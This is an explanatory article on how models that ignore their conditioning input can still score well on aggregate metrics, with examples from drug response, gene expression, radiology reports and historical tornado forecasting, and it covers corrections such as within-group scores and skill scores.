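# Detecting models that ignore their input but score well on aggregate metrics

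## What does it mean for a model to ignore its input?

A machine-learning model is a function, fitted to examples by a computer, that takes an input, such as a photograph and a question about it, and returns an output, such as an answer. Developers usually judge a model by an aggregate metric, a single number that averages or pools its performance over many test cases. A model is input-insensitive if its output hardly changes from one input to the next, and such a model can still score fairly well on an aggregate metric.

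Most input-insensitive models respond to some of their input but neglect the conditioning input, which is the part that the output should depend on. *PerturBench* (Wu, Nassar and colleagues, 2024) compared models that predict how a drug changes gene activity in a cell. One baseline was deliberately given the type of cell but not the drug, so it predicted the same response to every drug. Its average error (root-mean-square) was 0.026, while four models that did receive the drug had errors between 0.020 and 0.022. The baseline did worse, but nobody could tell from these five numbers that it had never received the drug.

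### A definition

We can write the model as a generator g(x, c, z), where c is the conditioning input, x is the context (everything else the model receives), and z is random noise, which lets the model produce different outputs for the same input. For a robot, x might be the camera image and c the spoken instruction. For an image generator, c might be the kind of picture the user wants. *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation* (Benny, Galanti and colleagues, 2020) writes such a generator as G(z, c), with no further context. Many models have no z and always return the same output for the same input.

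Let Y stand for the output. The model is fully insensitive to c when

I(Y; C | X) = 0

over the inputs that the evaluation uses. The quantity on the left is the conditional mutual information between output and conditioning input, given the context. Suppose someone already knows the context and then sees the output. The conditional mutual information is the average number of bits by which the output reduces that person's uncertainty about c. At zero, the output is no help at all in guessing c. An equivalent statement, which McGill University's *COMP760, Summary of Lecture 13* gives as a remark, is that output and conditioning input are independent once the context is fixed: the model's outputs have the same distribution whichever c it received.

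In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) run this guessing game on a language model. They have the model write out its reasoning for each prompt in a batch of 64, then compute which prompt makes each piece of reasoning most probable. If the reasoning does not depend on the prompt, this procedure finds the right prompt one time in 64 (1.56%).

Conditioning on the context is necessary because the plain mutual information between Y and c can be wrong in both directions. It can be positive even when the model ignores c. Suppose a robot works in a kitchen, where people mostly ask it to wash things, and in a workshop, where they mostly ask it to fetch tools. A policy that uses only the camera image will still wash in the kitchen and fetch in the workshop, so its actions carry information about an instruction it never used. Conditioning on the image removes that information. The plain mutual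 information can also be zero when the model does use c. Suppose x and c are independent coin flips, and the output is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The output alone gives no information about c, but the output and x together determine c exactly, so the plain mutual information is 0 and the conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

Whether a model ignores an input, in this sense, depends on which inputs the evaluation uses. In *LangForce*, a paper on robot models, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that the conditional mutual information can never exceed H(C | X), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. If every scene in the data comes with exactly one instruction, that uncertainty is zero, and so is the conditional mutual information for every model. No measurement on such data can therefore detect whether a model depends on the instruction.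 Lian and colleagues go a little further than the bound supports when they conclude that a model trained on such data cannot learn to depend on the instruction. A model might still do so, and might follow a new instruction correctly if given one.

The same ambiguity arises in research on explaining models. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that when inputs correlate, one has to choose between describing the function and describing the data, and that the right choice depends on the application. The definition above describes a model together with a test set. Learning about the function alone requires building the pairings of x and c that the test set lacks and running the model on them.

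A positive value is only weak evidence that a model uses its input well. Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, gave seven language models a task adapted from a board game, in which the player picks a clue from a fixed menu to point a partner towards a hidden pair of objects. Every model's choice depended on the objects under each of three scoring rules, but in 8 of the 21 combinations of model and rule, the clues were not distinguishably better than clues picked at random. Repeatability is even weaker evidence, because a model that picks one option 93% of the time, whatever the objects, will make the same choice in two runs on the same input about 87% of the time.

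### Ignoring the condition versus lacking variety

Two quite different faults can make a model's outputs look too much alike, and a standard identity, the law of total variance, separates them. For a numerical output and a fixed context,

Var(output) = variance of the averages across conditions + average variance within a condition.

A hypothetical generator produces body heights for either a ten-year-old or an adult, with both requested equally often. If real ten-year-olds average 140 cm and adults 170 cm, each average is 15 cm from the overall mean of 155 cm, so the variance across conditions is 225 cm². If the standard deviation is 8 cm in each group, the variance within a condition is 64 cm², and the total variance is 289 cm².

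Suppose the generator ignores the request and draws a random person from the whole population each time. Both conditions then have the same average, so the variance across conditions is 0. The variance within a condition rises to 289, and the total stays the same. Checking only the total would therefore miss the fault. A generator with the other fault returns 140 for every child and 170 for every adult. It follows the request, but its variance within a condition is 0, compared with 64 in the data. This is a fault only because the real heights vary; a model meant to predict the average height should have no spread within a condition.

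Equal average outputs do not prove that a model is fully insensitive to its input. Benny and colleagues describe two classes of points that form rings around the same centre, one with radius 1 and one with radius 3. Both averages sit at the centre, so the variance across conditions is zero, even though any single point's distance from the centre identifies its class. The variance test is therefore weaker than mutual information, because zero variance shows only that the *average* output does not depend on the condition, while zero mutual information rules out any dependence.

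For outputs such as text, which have no natural average, entropy can take the place of variance. Wang and colleagues use the identity

H(output) = I(input; output) + H(output | input),

where H(output | input) is the variety among answers to one and the same input. They apply it to language-model agents in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Developers commonly monitor such training by the variety within an input. Wang and colleagues found agents whose reasoning stayed varied on every single prompt while becoming interchangeable between prompts, a condition they call template collapse. Across their experiments, an estimate of the mutual information correlated with final task performance at +0.39. For the entropy measures the correlation was slightly negative, between −0.11 and −0.14. A correlation of 0.39 is modest, but the usual monitor pointed in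 the wrong direction.

Some metrics mix the two kinds of variety. The Inception Score, long a standard measure for image generators, is higher when a separate classifier can label each picture confidently and the pictures spread over many labels. Benny and colleagues prove that it equals a between-class factor multiplied by a within-class factor. If a generator for ten classes ignores the requested class and produces a flawless picture of a random class, its between-class factor is 1, the worst possible value, and its within-class factor is 10. Its Inception Score is therefore 10, the highest possible for ten classes.

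*Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a milder form of this problem with two sets of pictures of dogs and birds. One set showed many breeds in response to similar prompts. The other showed the same dog and the same bird in the many different scenes that the prompts asked for. Diversity scores that disregard the prompts ranked the second set higher, though its variety came from the prompts.

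### Four failures with similar names

The literature has several names for outputs that vary too little. The table classifies four of them by the two kinds of variation. A latent-variable model (third row) summarises each data point in a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the data point from that code.

| Name | What happens | Variation across conditions | Variation within a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
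| Constant prediction | The model returns one output for every case | None | None |
| Mode collapse | A generator produces far less variety than the data | May survive or vanish | Too little |
| Posterior collapse | The decoder ignores the latent code | None, if one treats the code as the condition | Whatever the decoder produces without the code |
| Neglect of one input among several | The output follows some inputs and ignores another | None for the neglected input, given the others | Any amount |

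Authors do not apply these distinctions consistently. Wu and colleagues use "mode collapse" for a model that predicts the same response for every drug but still distinguishes cell types, a failure that belongs in the last row. In *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025) call the last row "modality collapse", where a modality is a kind of input such as images or text. It is safer to check which variation is missing than to rely on the label.

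### Three reasons for insensitivity

A model may ignore an input c because c carries no information about the right answer, because the other inputs already supply that information, or because the model didn't learn to use c during training. Only the last reason is a defect of the model.

*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) makes these cases precise by splitting the information that two inputs carry about a target into four amounts: redundant information, which both inputs carry; the unique information that only the first carries; the unique information that only the second carries; and synergistic information, which is available only from both inputs together, as with the two coin flips above. Once x is known, c adds its unique information plus the synergistic information. If that sum is zero, a model loses nothing by ignoring c.

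Liang and colleagues estimate these amounts twice, once for the true answers in a dataset and once for a model's predictions. If c has value in the dataset but the model's predictions show no use of it, the fault is in the model. The estimates are rough, though. On an artificial dataset with 0.58 bits of redundant information, their two methods returned 0.16 and 0.29 bits, so they are better at identifying the dominant kind of information than at measuring it.

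A model may ignore an input because that input has no information about what the model predicts. Liang and colleagues studied patients with lower-grade glioma, a brain cancer, using both tissue images and genetic data. Nearly all the amounts of information about survival that they measured were close to zero, except for 0.06 bits unique to the genetic data. It is therefore reasonable for a model that predicts survival from both sources to disregard the images, at least with the image features they used.

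Robot training data are the clearest example of redundant input. A recording consists of many camera frames and a single instruction, and the frames often reveal the instruction. *APT* (2026) gives the example of a drawer in view, where the task is very probably to open or close it. Lian and colleagues measured the effect by training a robot model with the instructions masked. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in four parts. In three of the parts, each scene goes with one task, and the masked model succeeded in 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of trials, compared with 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for the same kind of model with instructions. In the fourth part, several tasks share a scene, and the masked model succeeded in only 9.8% of trials, compared with 97.4% for the model with instructions.

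That last figure shows that the ordinary model does use instructions where the data require it. On the other three parts, a near-tie reflects the tasks more than the model, because the instruction can be inferred from the scene. This redundancy can still do harm later, if the robot moves to a place where that inference no longer works.

Liang and colleagues attribute about 75% of the information in VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about images, to synergy. The dataset pairs the same question with different images that require different answers, so a model that ignores the image has failed to learn something the task requires. Synergy also seems to be the hardest kind of information for models to capture. Across ten types of model, the average amount captured was 0.41 for redundant information, 0.37 for unique and 0.21 for synergistic.

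There are at least two accounts of how training goes wrong. Chaudhuri and colleagues trace the problem to the part of the network that merges the inputs. When useful features of one input share neurons with noisy features of another, the network cannot use the second input without also picking up its noise, so training suppresses that input. Wang and colleagues describe a different cause in reinforcement learning. If all attempts at a prompt earn about the same reward, the reward gives training almost no direction. The regularisation terms then drive most of the training. They keep the model close to its starting point and its outputs varied, but they act the same way on every prompt and gradually reduce the differences between its responses to different prompts.

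### Three basic metrics

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between predictions and true values, so a perfect model scores 0. Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line. Adding a constant to the predictions or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change it. R-squared compares the model with the best constant guess, which is the average of the true values. It is 1 minus the model's total squared error divided by the total squared error of that guess. A perfect model scores 1. Always predicting the average scores 0, according to the documentation for *r2_score* in the Python library scikit-learn, and a worse model scores below 0.

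Suppose that the activity of one gene after four different perturbations is 2, 4, 6 and 8.

| Predictions | Mean squared error | Pearson correlation | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | undefined | 0 |
| 3, 4, 6, 7 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 12, 14, 16, 18 | 100 | 1 | −19 |

The predictions in the bottom row are all 10 too high, but the correlation is still perfect. The correlation is undefined for the constant in the top row, because the formula divides by the spread of the predictions, which is zero. The constant looks as bad as it should here, since only the perturbation differs between the four cases.

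## Why do averages and correlations reward a model that ignores its input?

Unlike those four measurements, real test sets are noisy and usually mix several sources of variation, and both of these help an input-insensitive model.

### Squared error favours cautious predictions

Suppose a model must give a single number a for an uncertain quantity Y. Its expected squared error is

E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (a − E[Y])².

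The first term doesn't depend on a, and the second is zero when a equals the average of Y. This holds for each input separately, so the best prediction under squared error is the conditional mean, the average outcome among cases with that input. If the input carries little information about the outcome, the best predictions all lie near the overall mean.

When the conditioning input explains little of the variance, even a perfect model scores only slightly better than the mean baseline. If the input accounts for 5% of the variance and noise for the other 95%, the perfect model has an error of 0.95 and the baseline has an error of 1.

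Real models do worse than this, because they have to learn the effects from noisy data. Say that the true effects average zero and have a variance of 1, and that the model's estimate of each effect is the truth plus independent noise with a variance of 4. If the model multiplies every estimate by b before predicting, its expected squared error is

(1 − b)² + 4b².

Full-sized estimates (b = 1) have an error of 4. Predicting zero for everything (b = 0) has an error of 1, so the constant wins easily. The minimum is at b = 1/5, where the error is 0.8. This is shrinkage to the mean, and it is the right response to noise for anyone who only wants a low squared error. But the resulting score, 0.8 against 1 for the constant, is poor evidence that the model can tell conditions apart. (For classification accuracy, the safe answer is the most common class.)

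### Differences between groups can supply the correlation

Suppose two drugs are each tested on two tumours. The true responses are 1 and 3 for one drug, and 7 and 9 for the other. A model that uses only the average response to each drug predicts 2, 2, 8 and 8.

The overall mean is 5, so the squared deviations of the true values from it add up to 16 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 40. Each prediction is off by 1, so the squared errors add up to 4, and R-squared is 1 − 4/40 = 0.9. The pooled correlation is 0.95. Yet for each drug, the model predicts the same value for both tumours, so it is useless for deciding which tumour will respond.

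A model can do even worse within each drug and still score well overall. If it predicts 3, 1, 9 and 7, it ranks the tumours backwards for both drugs, so the correlation within each drug is −1, but the pooled correlation is still 0.8. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

A model that predicts every group's mean exactly has an R-squared equal to the between-group share of the total variance, and its correlation is the square root of that share. Here the share is 36/40. Many kinds of groups can raise scores this way, including treated and untreated cells when all treatments cause a common shift.

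### Drug response

Cancer drug data have this structure. Laboratories expose cell lines (tumour cells that keep growing in culture) to many drugs and record the IC50, the concentration that halves the cells' survival. Drugs act at very different concentrations, so most of the variation in IC50 is between drugs. Researchers in personalised medicine hope to predict the remaining variation, to identify which tumours are unusually sensitive to a given drug.

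In *The specification game*, Codicè, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) tested models on 172,114 IC50 values from 948 cell lines and 223 drugs. They trained on some cell lines and tested on others. One version of their own model received no data about the cells, so it couldn't tell the new cell lines apart. Another received measurements of gene activity and proteins. They also built a dummy model that predicts each drug's average from the training data.

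*Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval* (Bernett, Iversen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar comparisons on another dataset. The last row of the table comes from an easier test in that paper, in which the cell lines and drugs had all appeared in training, but not in the same pairs.

| Model | Pooled correlation | Within drugs | Within cell lines |
|---|---|---|---|
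| Drug average (Codicè and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Model without cell data (same source) | 0.85 | 0 | about 0.88 |
| Model with cell data (same source) | 0.87 | 0.33 | about 0.88 |
| DIPK, a deep neural network (Bernett and colleagues) | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

The pooled correlation hides progress as well as failure. Adding the cell data raised it by only 0.02 but raised the correlation within drugs from nothing to 0.33.

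Bernett and colleagues also tested predictions made from simple averages. Predicting each cell line's average gave an R-squared of 0.060, predicting each drug's average gave 0.675, and combining the two gave 0.736. About half the models they tested did not significantly beat the combination. After removing both averages and testing on new cell lines, they found that DIPK explained 11% of the remaining variance, while a random forest, a much simpler method that averages many decision trees, explained 19%. So the models learn something about individual tumours, but much less than a correlation of 0.91 suggests.

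The choice of groups matters. *Pre-Training on In Vitro and Fine-Tuning on Patient-Derived Data* (2022) scores models within each cell line because doctors need to rank the available drugs for a new patient. The goal is sensible, but the table shows that using the same drug ranking for every patient can reach 0.88 on such a score.

A model can also score well within drugs while ignoring the drug, because some cell lines are fragile and respond to almost anything. Heo (2026), in *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction*, predicted responses to new drugs from each cell line's average response to other drugs. These predictions used no information about the new drug, yet reached a correlation of 0.645 within drugs. For comparison, the correlation between two versions of the same laboratory screen was only 0.754, averaged over nine drugs. Comparing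 cell lines under the same drug therefore tests whether a model uses the cell line, but to test whether it uses the drug, one should compare drugs on the same cell line.

Heo also reports that no description of the drug improved the within-drug correlation by more than 0.001 in ridge regression, a form of linear regression. This was almost inevitable, because drug features added to cell features in a linear model can only shift all of a drug's predictions up or down together, which leaves the correlation within that drug unchanged. A neural network gives a fairer test because it can model interactions between drug and cell features. In the neural network, chemical fingerprints of the drugs raised the within-drug correlation by 0.008.

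Heo's explanation is that a model trained on many kinds of drug learns an average response that fits none of them well. When he trained only on drugs with the same mechanism, the within-drug correlation rose from 0.425 to 0.799 for seven drugs that block the growth receptor EGFR. It did not improve for drugs that target the regulation of cell death, so averaging doesn't explain every case.

### Across genes and across people

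Models that predict a gene's activity from DNA have a similar problem. One prominent model, Enformer, reads nearly 200,000 letters of DNA around the start of a gene. Typical activity varies greatly from gene to gene, but two people's DNA around the same gene differs in relatively few letters.

*Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (Huang, Shuai et al., 2023) tested Enformer on the DNA of 421 people around 3,259 genes. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.55 with measured gene activity across genes within one person, but the correlations across people for one gene centred on zero. *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA* (Sasse, Ng et al., 2023) found the same pattern in brain tissue from 839 people, with a correlation of 0.58 across genes and an average of 0.01 across people.

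The average of 0.01 looks like insensitivity because positive and negative correlations cancelled. Sasse and colleagues found 598 genes for which Enformer's predictions correlated significantly with the measurements, and for 195 of these the correlation was negative. Enformer was often responding to a relevant variant, but in the wrong direction. Checking the whole distribution of within-group scores helps avoid mistaking such a model for an insensitive one.

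Simple linear models fitted separately to each of 1,570 genes had an average correlation of 0.26 across people, compared with 0.02 for Enformer, so the data did contain differences between people that a model could learn. Enformer probably missed them because it was trained on a single reference genome, which doesn't include different people's versions of the same gene.

Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues (2026) partly fixed this in *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data* by further training Enformer on pairs of people to predict the difference in a gene's activity between them. Whatever the two people share, including the gene's typical activity, cancels out, so the model can't reduce its error by learning gene averages. The correlation across new people rose from 0.06 to 0.28, about as high as the linear models achieved. Training on one person at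 a time raised it to 0.23.

None of this helped with genes absent from the additional training. Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026), in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, found the same limit with a different training method. So did *BEND 2.0* (2026), which fitted linear models to the DNA of 729 people. Using each person's own DNA instead of shuffled DNA raised the correlation by up to 0.062 for genes in the training data and by almost nothing for new gene regions.

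Newer base models don't seem to remove the limit either. *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* (2025) reports that AlphaGenome, a successor to Enformer, predicts the direction of differences better. But *Assessing large-scale genomic language models in predicting personal gene expression* (2025) found that models of this type could not predict differences between people at new genes, even when trained on data from individual people.

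A result from cancer is also encouraging. *GenVarFormer* (2025) describes a model of tumour mutations whose correlation across samples for each gene, including genes it had not seen in training, averaged 0.22. Tumours also come in subtypes with different typical activity, but predicting only the subtype's average gave 0.07, so subtype differences alone don't account for the result.

### Correlation does not depend on the size of the predictions

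For the earlier gene, whose activity was 2, 4, 6 and 8 after four perturbations, a model could predict 4.97, 4.99, 5.01 and 5.03. These predictions rise linearly with the true values, so the correlation is 1. But for most practical purposes the model predicts a constant. Its mean squared error is 4.90, barely below the mean baseline's 5, and its R-squared is 0.02.

Whether correlation is enough depends on the use. *Pre-Training on In Vitro and Fine-Tuning on Patient-Derived Data* defends it by arguing that someone choosing the best drug needs only the right order. A doctor or biologist who needs to know how large an effect will be needs more than the order. Drusinsky and colleagues report R-squared alongside correlation, and in their plots Enformer's predictions often varied little from person to person. The drawback of R-squared is that it also penalises a model whose outputs are merely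 in different units.

Shrinkage can also produce a small spread, so a small spread doesn't prove that a model is faulty. In the earlier example with noisy estimates, the full-sized predictions and those shrunk to a fifth have the same correlation with the true effects, 0.45, but the shrunk ones have a fifth of the squared error. Reporting the spread of the predictions next to the spread of the true values helps readers see the amount of shrinkage.

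### When predictions are exactly constant

Rounding the four predictions above to one decimal place makes them all 5.0, so their correlation goes from perfect to undefined. Evaluators then have to decide how to score an undefined correlation. The drug average gives every cell line the same prediction for a drug, and the table above scores its undefined correlations as zero.

Counting videos with identical scores as zero, rather than leaving them out, can change the results. In *ReactionBench*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI models to score how strongly a person reacts at two to five marked moments of a video. For each of 250 videos, they compared the scores with human ratings using Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. Models that scored the moments one at a time often gave every moment in a video the same number. The researchers count the correlation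 for such a video as zero, but also report averages without these videos. The table shows the four best models.

| Model | Videos with constant scores | Average, counted as zero | Average, dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41 of 250 | 0.329 | 0.394 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9 of 250 | 0.316 | 0.328 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 44 of 226 | 0.267 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59 of 250 | 0.255 | 0.334 |

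Dropping the constant cases moves Gemini from second place to fourth and Qwen3.5-9B from fourth to second. The margins of error are about ±0.1, so neither ranking is firm.

The effect on the comparison with humans is much larger. Individual human raters, who used a four-step scale, gave constant ratings in 536 of 956 cases. Zhao and colleagues scored single raters and Gemini, which in this test saw the whole video at once, against the remaining raters. With constants counted as zero, the humans averaged 0.222 and Gemini 0.166, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With constants dropped, the humans averaged 0.557 and Gemini 0.189. The gap grows mostly because dropping constants removes the cases in which the human raters saw no difference.

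Counting constant predictions as zero seems the better default, because a random order also scores zero on average. Dropping them lets a model raise its average by giving constant scores on the hard cases. But counting them as zero still helps a model that would otherwise do worse than chance. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B further on a mixture of tasks and raised its average from 0.024 to 0.157 when it saw whole videos. Its scores also became constant for 153 of the 250 videos, up from none. Most of the gain came from better predictions on the other 97 videos, but 0.030 of it came from constant scores replacing predictions that had been slightly worse than chance. Zhao and colleagues recommend publishing the rate of constant predictions with the score, which would make such a change visible.

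### Scoring within groups, and what it costs

The usual remedy for pooled scores is to compute the correlation separately within each group and average the results. In *Overcoming limitations in current measures of drug response*, Ovchinnikova, Born and colleagues (2024) instead proposed transforming the data by z-scoring each drug's responses, which means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Codicè and colleagues object that nobody can compute these for a drug without measured responses, so they prefer to keep the data unchanged and change only how they group the scores.

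Small groups make the within-group score noisy. When there is no real relationship, a correlation over n cases has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). In the data of Bernett and colleagues, the number of cell lines per drug ranges from 3 to 793, with a median of 430. Chance alone produces a typical deviation of 0.05 for the median drug and 0.71 for the drug with the fewest cell lines. A plain average gives both drugs the same weight. Heo leaves out drugs with fewer than five observations.

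In ReactionBench, an extreme case, 145 of the 250 videos have only two marked moments, so the correlation for each of those videos can only be 1, −1 or undefined. A model that guesses the order at random would still average between about −0.11 and 0.11 over all 250 videos. Three of the seven models scored below 0.05 when they saw whole videos, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

Within-group scores also have a lower ceiling, because removing the differences between groups removes signal but leaves the measurement noise. Even an excellent model can't get near 1. A within-drug correlation of 0.56 is more fairly compared with something like 0.754, the agreement between Heo's two laboratory screens, than with a pooled correlation of 0.91.

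To avoid the problem of tiny groups, Bernett and colleagues subtract the drug and cell-line averages from both the predictions and the true values, then compute one correlation over what remains. The random forest's score on this measure fell from 0.43 on new cell lines to 0.29 on cell lines from tissues absent from its training data, while the ordinary pooled scores hardly changed.

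## What would a constant answer score?

Subtracting averages is one way to remove the credit a model gets without using its input. It is easier to score a constant answer on the same test and see how much credit it gets. Meteorologists have made this comparison since 1884, when John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment. From March to May he issued forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, mostly for periods of eight hours. Each forecast amounted to "tornado" or "no tornado".

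| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time, without looking at a weather map, would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2% (Murphy, *The Finley Affair*, 1996).

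Finley's forecasts were still informative, since a tornado followed 28% of his warnings but only 0.9% of his other forecasts. So a model can score lower than a constant answer and still be using its input. But a score of 96.6% on this test is not evidence of skill.

### Skill scores

We can rescale any score so that the baseline gets 0 and a perfect forecaster gets 1. Subtracting the baseline takes care of the first condition, and dividing by the distance from the baseline to a perfect score takes care of the second:

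skill = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

With the constant as the baseline, Finley's skill is (2,708 − 2,752)/(2,803 − 2,752) = −0.86. R-squared is the same formula applied to squared error, with the mean as the baseline. (When noise puts a perfect score out of reach, a positive control can take its place.)

Gilbert used chance as the baseline. He set aside the 2,680 easy cases, leaving 123 in which a tornado was forecast, occurred, or both. If Finley had issued his 100 warnings at random, about 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 of them would have been correct. The skill is then (28 − 1.8)/(123 − 1.8) = 0.216.

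In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle applied the same correction to the whole table. A random forecaster who warned as often as Finley would be right 94.74% of the time, so Finley's skill is (96.61 − 94.74)/(100 − 94.74) = 0.355. Meteorologists now call this the Heidke skill score, and most other fields call it Cohen's kappa.

The same forecasts therefore have a skill of −0.86 relative to the constant and 0.355 relative to chance. The random forecaster is less accurate than the constant because nearly all of its 100 warnings are wrong. A model with a positive kappa can still be less accurate than the best constant.

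Two other common corrections date from this episode. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on occasions with a tornado (28/51) and on occasions without one (2,680/2,752), or 0.761 for Finley. A constant forecast is always right on one kind of occasion and always wrong on the other, so it scores 0.5. Putting 0.761 and 0.5 into the skill formula gives 0.523. The philosopher C. S. Peirce published this measure in November 1884. The Matthews coefficient is the Pearson correlation between forecasts and outcomes when both are coded as 0 or 1. Doolittle proposed its square in 1885.

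All these corrections give a constant answer no credit, but they can differ in how they score other forecasters. The last column of the table below describes a hypothetical forecaster who issues 1,051 warnings, catching all 51 tornadoes but raising 1,000 false alarms.

| Measure | Finley | Always "no tornado" | 1,051 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.966 | 0.982 | 0.643 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.761 | 0.5 | 0.818 |
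| Cohen's kappa | 0.355 | 0 | 0.060 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.377 | undefined | 0.176 |

The hypothetical forecaster ranks first on balanced accuracy, because 1,000 false alarms are only 36% of the quiet occasions. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, notes that Peirce's measure approaches the hit rate when events are rare. Finley ranks first on kappa and the Matthews coefficient, because 95% of the hypothetical forecaster's warnings are false. The right choice depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed tornado, which none of these measures takes into account.

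Doolittle had little faith in his own correction. He objected to averaging two such different kinds of forecast, and wrote that removing chance from the average "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". The climatologist Wladimir Köppen preferred to compare the weather that followed each kind of forecast. Tornadoes followed 28% of Finley's forecasts of a tornado and 0.9% of his forecasts of no tornado. This comparison is probably the period's most useful idea for detecting input-insensitivity, because if forecasts have no connection with the weather, the two percentages should be about equal, however rare tornadoes are.

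### Radiology reports written without the image

Radiologists describe normal organs in standard sentences, so a single fixed report can resemble most real ones. Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2021), in *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation*, used fixed reports to test networks that write reports from chest X-rays. For three of their metrics, they searched the training reports for the one that scored best when paired with every patient. They built a second fixed report by joining frequent words and word pairs, without requiring it to be grammatical.

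On a dataset from Indiana University, a fixed report reached a diagnostic accuracy of 0.91, compared with 0.877 for Show, Attend and Tell, a well-known image-captioning network. A fixed report also beat the network on BLEU-4 and METEOR, two measures of overlap in wording. When Babar and colleagues shuffled the network's reports among the patients, its diagnostic accuracy fell only to 0.862, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. Any benefit the network got from the images was too small for this metric to show clearly, though this doesn't prove that it ignored them.

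Diagnostic accuracy has the same weakness here as accuracy had for tornadoes. A program extracts labels for 14 categories from each report, and most of the labels for any one patient are negative. *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated radiology reports of chest X-rays* (Babar, van Laarhoven and colleagues, 2021) tested two versions of the same network on the same dataset. Their accuracies were 0.86 and 0.88, but their recall, the share of positive labels they found, was only 0.21 and 0.23.

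The problem persists with better metrics and newer models. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to match the findings in a generated report with those in the radiologist's report, and counts the clinically significant errors. Its constant answer is a template that describes everything as normal. Across ten models and three chest X-ray datasets, the model was significantly better than the template in 6 of 30 comparisons. On MIMIC-CXR, a large hospital dataset, the best model averaged 2.08 clinically significant errors per report, compared with 2.53 for the template. For CT scans, 38 of 41 comparisons favoured the template and two favoured the model.

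The template does well because it reports no disease, so it can't report one that isn't there. To beat it, a model has to report more correct findings than unsupported ones. The CT models conveyed at most 38% of the significant findings and added between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported ones per report. Some of these additions had little to do with the scan. One model, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy in 84% of the scans in one dataset, including 86% of those where the radiologist had described a prostate.

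CT-CHAT also does poorly on a comparison like Köppen's and Peirce's. It reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in 57% of the patients whose radiologist mentioned it and in 49% of the others. For NV-Reason-CT, one of the two models that beat the template, the figures were 47% and 11%. CT-CHAT found more of the cases, but it reported atelectasis almost as often in patients who didn't have it.

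Losing to the template is still weaker evidence against a model than it sounds, because the count treats a missed disease and an invented one of the same seriousness as equally bad, and the template misses every disease. Some "unsupported" findings may also be real ones that the radiologist left out. Corbière and colleagues checked how much this could matter on two of the CT datasets. Even in the most favourable comparison on each, between 43% and 69% of the unsupported claims would have to be excusable for the model to match the template.

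The simplest constant answer is an empty report. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) proposes a metric that compares a report's claims with another AI model's findings from the image. A report with no claims scores exactly 0, and a report can score below 0 if its claims contradict the image. But a template that describes every image as normal would still earn credit for denying diseases that most patients don't have.

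### Baselines that use a little of the input

A baseline can also use a small part of the input and ignore the rest. In *What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?*, Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues (2019) built two such baselines for predicting an object's three-dimensional shape from one picture. The usual metric is intersection over union, the volume that the predicted and true shapes share divided by the total volume they cover together.

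The first baseline sorted the training shapes into 500 clusters and averaged the shapes in each. It then used an image classifier to choose a cluster and returned that cluster's average. The second baseline looked up a training shape that seemed to match the picture. Neither worked out any geometry from the picture, but the lookup had a higher average score than all three leading networks tested, and the clustering baseline beat two of them.

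The clustering baseline is like predicting each drug's average response, because it gives the same answer for every picture in a cluster. Tatarchenko and colleagues conclude that the networks recognise objects rather than really reconstruct them. For most kinds of object, the networks' scores were distributed much like the baselines'. This fits their conclusion but doesn't prove it, because different methods can produce similar scores. At the least, the average score couldn't distinguish reconstruction from looking up a similar object. The dataset probably made this worse by showing all objects of a kind in the same orientation.

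A classifier can also respond to its input but merge the classes that matter most. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) audited a model that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda into critical, urgent and routine. The project accepted any model whose recall on critical cases was at least 0.95. One version passed with 0.975, but its recall on urgent cases was 0.008 because it labelled 7,633 of the 7,793 urgent messages as critical.

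Under the skill formula, the rule fails because a model that calls everything critical has perfect recall on critical cases. The baseline therefore equals the perfect score, which leaves no room to show skill. The version's weakness is visible in its precision, the share of its "critical" labels that were correct. This was 0.5337, almost the same as the 0.5349 it would get by labelling every critical and urgent message as critical.

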